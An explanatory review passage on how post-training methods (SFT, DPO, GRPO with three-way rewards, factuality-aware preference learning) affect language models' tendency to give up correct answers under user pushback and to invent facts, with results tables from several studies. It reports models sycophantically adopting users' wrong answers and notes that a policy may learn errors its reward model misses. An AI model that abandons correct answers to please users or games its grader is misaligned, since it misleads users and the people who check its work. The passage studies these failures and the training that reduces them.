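Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 60% and "Sydney" 30%. The lead of "Canberra", measured as the natural logarithm of their ratio, is 0.69. The user writes "I think the answer is Sydney", which lowers the lead by 1.0, and the model switches to "Sydney". A trained version starts with 95% for "Canberra" and 4% for "Sydney", a lead of 3.17. The same sentence again lowers the lead by 1.0, but the model still answers "Canberra". The trained model looks more resistant to the user's claim only because it started with a larger lead.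 An equally large lead for a wrong answer would make that answer just as hard to correct.

The researchers therefore compared models on questions where the models had similar leads. In one set of tests, a claim about the answer came before the question, and its source varied from a professor to a stranger who is almost always wrong. Every base model already took account of the source, and in 196 of 200 comparisons between two kinds of claim, the kind that influenced the base model more also influenced its released version more. Deferring to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining.

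The result was different in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models kept most of their answers, and almost all of their firm ones. Every trained version gave up its answers more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness. Most released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers, and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

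Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. When a sentence such as "I think the answer is Sydney" came before the question, trained models adopted the user's wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the user sent the sentence after the model had answered, the range rose to 61% to 100%. OLMo 2 gave up even its firmest answers every time. Qwen 2.5 was the exception, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so the training does not inevitably cause this weakness.

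The models already gave way in conversation after SFT. DPO then made Tülu 3 less likely to do so and OLMo 2 more likely. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in their pushback test, with a decrease for Tülu 3 and an increase for OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. In two independent studies, then, the effect of preference training on this behaviour depended on the developer's data and methods.

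Base models often gave way to users' objections in Yang and colleagues' test but seldom did in Yao and colleagues'. Differences in the objections probably explain much of this. Yang and colleagues' users went on to appeal to authority, offer reasons and cite sources, while Yao and colleagues' user gave no reason. When that user did name another answer, the base version of Llama 3.1, from which Tülu 3 was trained, switched about half the time.

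The main experiments in these two studies used only small models, and Yao and colleagues read only the first letter of an answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that reasons at length before replying to an objection might behave differently. Developers of open models also often take SFT examples from other companies' assistants, which have already had preference training, so a habit that appears at SFT could still have come from that earlier training.

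## Rewards for correct answers and for admitting ignorance

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that SFT can also teach a model to invent facts. According to the AI news site The Decoder, he used questions about *Star Wars* as examples. When a training example asks for the film's genre, which the model learned in pretraining, SFT teaches it to state what it knows. But if the model never learned the name of the film about Han Solo, training it to answer that question teaches it to produce a title anyway. The model may then also invent answers about other films it doesn't know.

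The people who write the examples can't prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Copying a stronger model doesn't help either. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would invent facts more often, because those answers contain many facts the small model never learned.

Schulman's remedy combines SFT with reinforcement learning. SFT can show a model how to express doubt, question a premise or admit a mistake. Reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do so, because the reward depends on whether the model's own answer was right.

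In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) restated the argument and added that reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never outputs it, so some SFT has to come first. Goldberg suggested a high reward for right answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers, but warned that the balance would be hard to get right.

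Readers of the essay raised two objections. One was that InstructGPT's SFT models made up information less often than its PPO models. But that result came from tasks where the prompt contained the necessary information, while Goldberg's argument concerns questions a model must answer from memory. The other was that SFT might teach the model the missing fact instead of a habit of guessing. Goldberg had already acknowledged this possibility, but noted that memorising single answers helps little with the many questions outside the training data.

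A later experiment largely supports Schulman. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to factual questions from the CRAG dataset. When the model had to answer from memory, the share of wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%, and it stopped abstaining altogether. When the prompt included retrieved documents, wrong answers rose only from 43.5% to 49.3%. But the fine-tuning also cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 83.0% to 16.3%, so the damage went beyond its ability to judge whether it knew an answer.

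### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. Kalai and colleagues propose this kind of scoring for tests, and here it serves as a training reward. A guess with a probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer when its confidence is above 50% and otherwise abstain. A two-way reward, which gives −1 to anything except a right answer, makes guessing the better choice at any confidence:

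| Question | Chance that the guess is right | Average reward for guessing | "I don't know", three-way reward | "I don't know", two-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 60% | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| Birthplace of a minor poet, from five likely towns | 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Birthday of an obscure person | 0.3% | −0.99 | 0 | −1 |

GRPO can apply the three-way reward without a confidence estimate from the model. Suppose the policy answers the birthday question with seven wrong dates and three replies of "I don't know". The two-way reward gives all ten −1, so the model learns nothing. Under the three-way reward the average is −0.7, which gives "I don't know" an advantage of 1.53 and the wrong dates −0.65. If ten answers about Australia's capital include six of "Canberra", three of "Sydney" and one "I don't know", the average is 0.3, and "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.33.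 Training therefore makes abstaining more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and less likely when the reverse is true.

To abstain at the right times on new questions, the model also needs some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. Schulman thought models had such a sign, at least for simple questions.

Ordinary comparisons are poorly suited to setting the threshold. Schulman pointed out that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which answer is better but gives little indication of how much better. Judges may all rank "Canberra" above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above "Sydney", but the threshold depends on the distances between the scores. If "Sydney" scores 0, "I don't know" 1 and "Canberra" 2, guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance when confidence is above 50%. If "Canberra" scores 10 instead, the threshold drops to 10%. In a Bradley-Terry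 model, these distances reflect how consistently judges chose one answer over another, which may have little to do with how much harm a wrong answer would cause.

### Comparisons checked for facts

Training on comparisons can still teach accuracy if the more accurate answer is ranked higher. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) ranked answers by automatic estimates of their factual accuracy and trained models on the rankings. *FLAME* (2024) used separate rewards for factual accuracy and for following instructions.

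*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* proposes a simpler method for correcting an existing dataset. It starts from about 80,000 comparisons by people and models. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer factual or false, and a language model writes additional false answers. If a judge preferred a false answer to a factual one, the program swaps their rankings. For example, if a judge chose a confident "Sydney" over a plain "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, "Canberra" becomes the preferred answer. After balancing, about 45,000 comparisons remain.

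The method also changes the DPO loss for pairs in which A is factual and B is false:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (log(new A / old A) − log(new B / old B) − λ))

The researchers set λ (lambda) to 100. In ordinary DPO, the training signal weakens as the gap between the two answers grows. With a λ this large, the signal stays near full strength until the gap approaches 100, so factual differences influence training much more than differences in style.

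They tested seven chat models. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 10, and an answer below 5 counted as a hallucination:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
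| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Ordinary DPO raised the error rate in five of the seven models. The new method lowered it in six but raised it in Gemma 2 2B. For Qwen3 8B, most of the improvement came from the change in the loss. Swapping the labels under ordinary DPO reduced errors from 30.2% to 28.0%, while changing the loss without swapping the labels reduced them to 15.0%.

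GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the results would not reveal any error it passed on to the models. Its scores did agree fairly well with people's on a sample of answers (a correlation of 0.8). On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a more independent check, Qwen2.5 14B chose the true answer 58.5% of the time after the new training, up from 50.0%. The paper does not count abstentions separately, so it can't show how often a model replaced a false answer with "I don't know" rather than with a true one.

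In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that teaching a model to say "I don't know" merely conceals its errors. They instead use comparisons to teach it facts during an extra round of pretraining. For each known fact, a program finds the base model's most probable wrong answers and pairs them with the right one, so no person or model has to judge the answers. If a model favours "Sydney" as Australia's capital, training would lower the probability of "Sydney" so that the probability of "Canberra" can rise.

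DPO alone reduced Qwen3 4B's accuracy on PopQA from 13.1% to 9.7%. Liu and colleagues explain that when the right answer starts with a very low probability, DPO tends to lower the wrong answer's probability instead of raising the right one's. They therefore combined DPO with ordinary training to predict the right answer, which raised accuracy to 37.7%. Prediction training alone raised it to 30.0%. Preference training can therefore help a model learn facts, but much of the gain here came from training it to predict the right answers.

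### Three-way rewards in practice

Wei and colleagues, at the University of Virginia and Meta, tested the +1, −1 and 0 rewards with GRPO. They trained on CRAG, and a language model compared each answer with a reference answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
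| SFT on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| DPO | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| GRPO, two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the arithmetic. Changing to the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the three-way model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the SFT and two-way models were wrong nearly every time.

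The method in the third row teaches abstention by SFT alone. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the example answer with "I don't know". This helped, but the labels reflect what the model knew before training and can't change as the model does.

Fresh answers also mattered for DPO. After three rounds of DPO, each with newly generated comparisons, Llama answered 57.5% of questions correctly and 29.5% incorrectly. A fourth round made both figures worse.

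When the model had no documents to consult, the three-way reward reduced wrong answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 16.3%, but right answers also fell, from 40.1% to 38.7%. Most of the improvement came from the model abstaining. With documents, the model also gave more right answers, probably because it learned to use the documents better.

Changing the reward for "I don't know" moved the model's behaviour in the expected direction. If that reward is u, guessing pays when confidence is above (1 + u) / 2:

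| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence at which guessing pays | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues consider 0 the best setting, but their score is right answers minus wrong ones, which is exactly what that setting rewards. The last row might suit a medical service better, and the first row a quiz game.

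The reward also depends on an accurate grader. When the researchers replaced the language model grader with a rule-based check, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of the questions and got none right. This is probably because the check marks many correct answers as wrong for their wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

The low error rate does not seem to depend on which model graded the test. With three different graders, the three-way model's share of wrong answers ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%. The training also carried over to school mathematics, where Llama's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its right answers rose slightly.

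### Questions that have no answer

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers made models more likely to answer unanswerable mathematics problems. If every training problem has a solution, a model earns no extra reward for checking whether a question can be answered.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Song and colleagues' unanswerable problems to reverse this. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B, on trivia and mathematics questions, and a quarter of the mathematics problems had no answer. For short questions, a program gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. A guess therefore has a higher expected reward than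 a refusal whenever its chance of being correct is above 10%, so this reward discourages only guesses that are very unlikely to be right.

| Result | Qwen3 4B before | Qwen3 4B after | MiMo 7B before | MiMo 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics problems recognised | 5.5% | 74.2% | 40.6% | 84.4% |
| TriviaQA: right | 33.7% | 45.4% | 36.5% | 45.9% |
| TriviaQA: wrong | 65.9% | 28.9% | 61.5% | 27.9% |
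| SimpleQA: right | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 70.6% | 13.0% | 51.1% | 14.2% |

On SimpleQA, where these small models know very few of the answers, nearly all the improvement came from declining to answer. On TriviaQA, which also supplied training questions, correct answers increased as well. MiMo first became more cautious, with errors falling sharply in the first 40 training steps, and its correct answers began to rise steadily only after that.

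This caution depended on the prompt. In a separate test, the researchers told the model in only half of the training prompts to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without the instruction, it recognised none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers put such an instruction in the system prompt. A low error rate on a test that invites abstention may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves when a user asks a question without that invitation.

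### Long answers that say too little

A long answer is rarely entirely right or wrong, so a three-way reward doesn't fit it well. Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, split each answer into claims and check them against documents. An answer earned 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content.

For Qwen3 4B, the share of supported claims rose on all three tests, but the answers became much shorter. Multiplying the two gives the number of supported claims in an average answer:

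| Test | Supported claims, before and after | Claims per answer, before and after | Supported claims per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from memory (FActScore) | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Broad factual questions (LongFact) | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Questions about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding) | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |

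Readers got more true information and far fewer errors in biographies, but in answers to questions about a document, they lost almost half of the true information to avoid a fairly small number of errors. When the researchers added a reward for the number of claims, the answers became longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy of those they compared.

In a follow-up, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, instead rewarded answers for including what the question calls for. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist of required and optional points for every question, and GPT-OSS-120B merged the two. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points, and up to 0.2 more for optional points once it has covered all the required ones. The full reward is

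0.5 × support + 0.4 × checklist score + 0.1 × preference

Support is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. Preference is 1 if a model prefers the answer to one generated before training. Without the preference term, a fully supported answer gets a reward of 0.58 if it covers a quarter of the required points and 0.82 if it covers all of them. A reward for support alone would give both answers 1, and the answer that covers fewer points is easier to get right.

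The researchers trained Qwen3 4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document:

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Qwen: support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Qwen: checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
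| Qwen: combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Llama: before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Llama: support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| Llama: checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |
| Llama: combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |

Rewarding support alone made the models leave out much of what the questions asked for. It also made them worse at creative writing, which the accuracy test did not cover. The combined reward improved both models' support, coverage and creative writing compared with the starting model, but support rose much less than when it was rewarded alone. For biographies written from memory, hardly any answers were fully supported with any of the rewards. The researchers attribute this to facts the models had never learned.

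Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, used a stricter rule: an answer earns points for good writing only if the reward model finds no false passage in it. Qwen3 4B's hallucination rate on questions about supplied documents fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, while its creative-writing score rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. Wang and colleagues had found that all-or-nothing rewards damage creative writing. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues also trained on creative-writing prompts, mostly at the start. The same reward model guided the training and measured the error rates, so the policy may partly have learned to make errors that the reward model misses.

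### Where the standard of truth comes from

Ordinary RLHF rewards the answers people prefer, whether or not those people know the facts. The methods in this section instead score answers against a standard such as a reference answer or a document. If a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the reference answer is still Canberra, so the model earns no reward for agreeing.

Whether such a reward counts as AI feedback depends on how the developer applies it. The exact-match reward for short questions doesn't count, because a program can compute it, and neither do Liu and colleagues' comparisons built from known facts. The labels from GPT-4o-mini clearly count, because a language model judges what is true, just as one judges what is harmless in Constitutional AI. The three-way reward falls in between. A language model supplies the score, which makes it RLAIF by the usual definition,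 but the model only has to compare two answers, which doesn't require knowledge of the fact itself. For long answers, the grader has to do more. It must identify the claims, find the relevant evidence and, in the checklist method, help determine what a good answer contains.

Yu and colleagues' reward model is closer to RLHF. It learned to find false passages from text in which people had marked them, and it was also trained on comparisons of writing quality. People still supplied the training signal, but they marked errors by checking the text against a source, which is a more definite task than choosing the answer they liked better.

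Other researchers use signals from the model being trained. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) take the reward from the model's internal activity, which contains information about whether a claim is factual, and train the model to correct claims it is unsure of. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes RLCR, which has the model give a confidence score with each answer. RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90% without lowering accuracy. Readers can then decide how much confidence is enough, whereas a three-way reward fixes the threshold during training.

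### Guessing in larger models

Wei and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's leading models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5, alongside Llama 3.3 70B before and after training with the three-way reward. These are the averages over four sets of factual questions, including CRAG:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66.7% | 32.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 28.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 50.7% | 28.6% | 20.7% |
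| Llama 3.3 70B, after training | 50.9% | 21.0% | 28.1% |

OpenAI's models answered more questions correctly, but when they didn't have the right answer, they usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. The three-way reward made Llama abstain more often, which reduced its wrong answers by about a quarter, while its share of right answers stayed almost the same.
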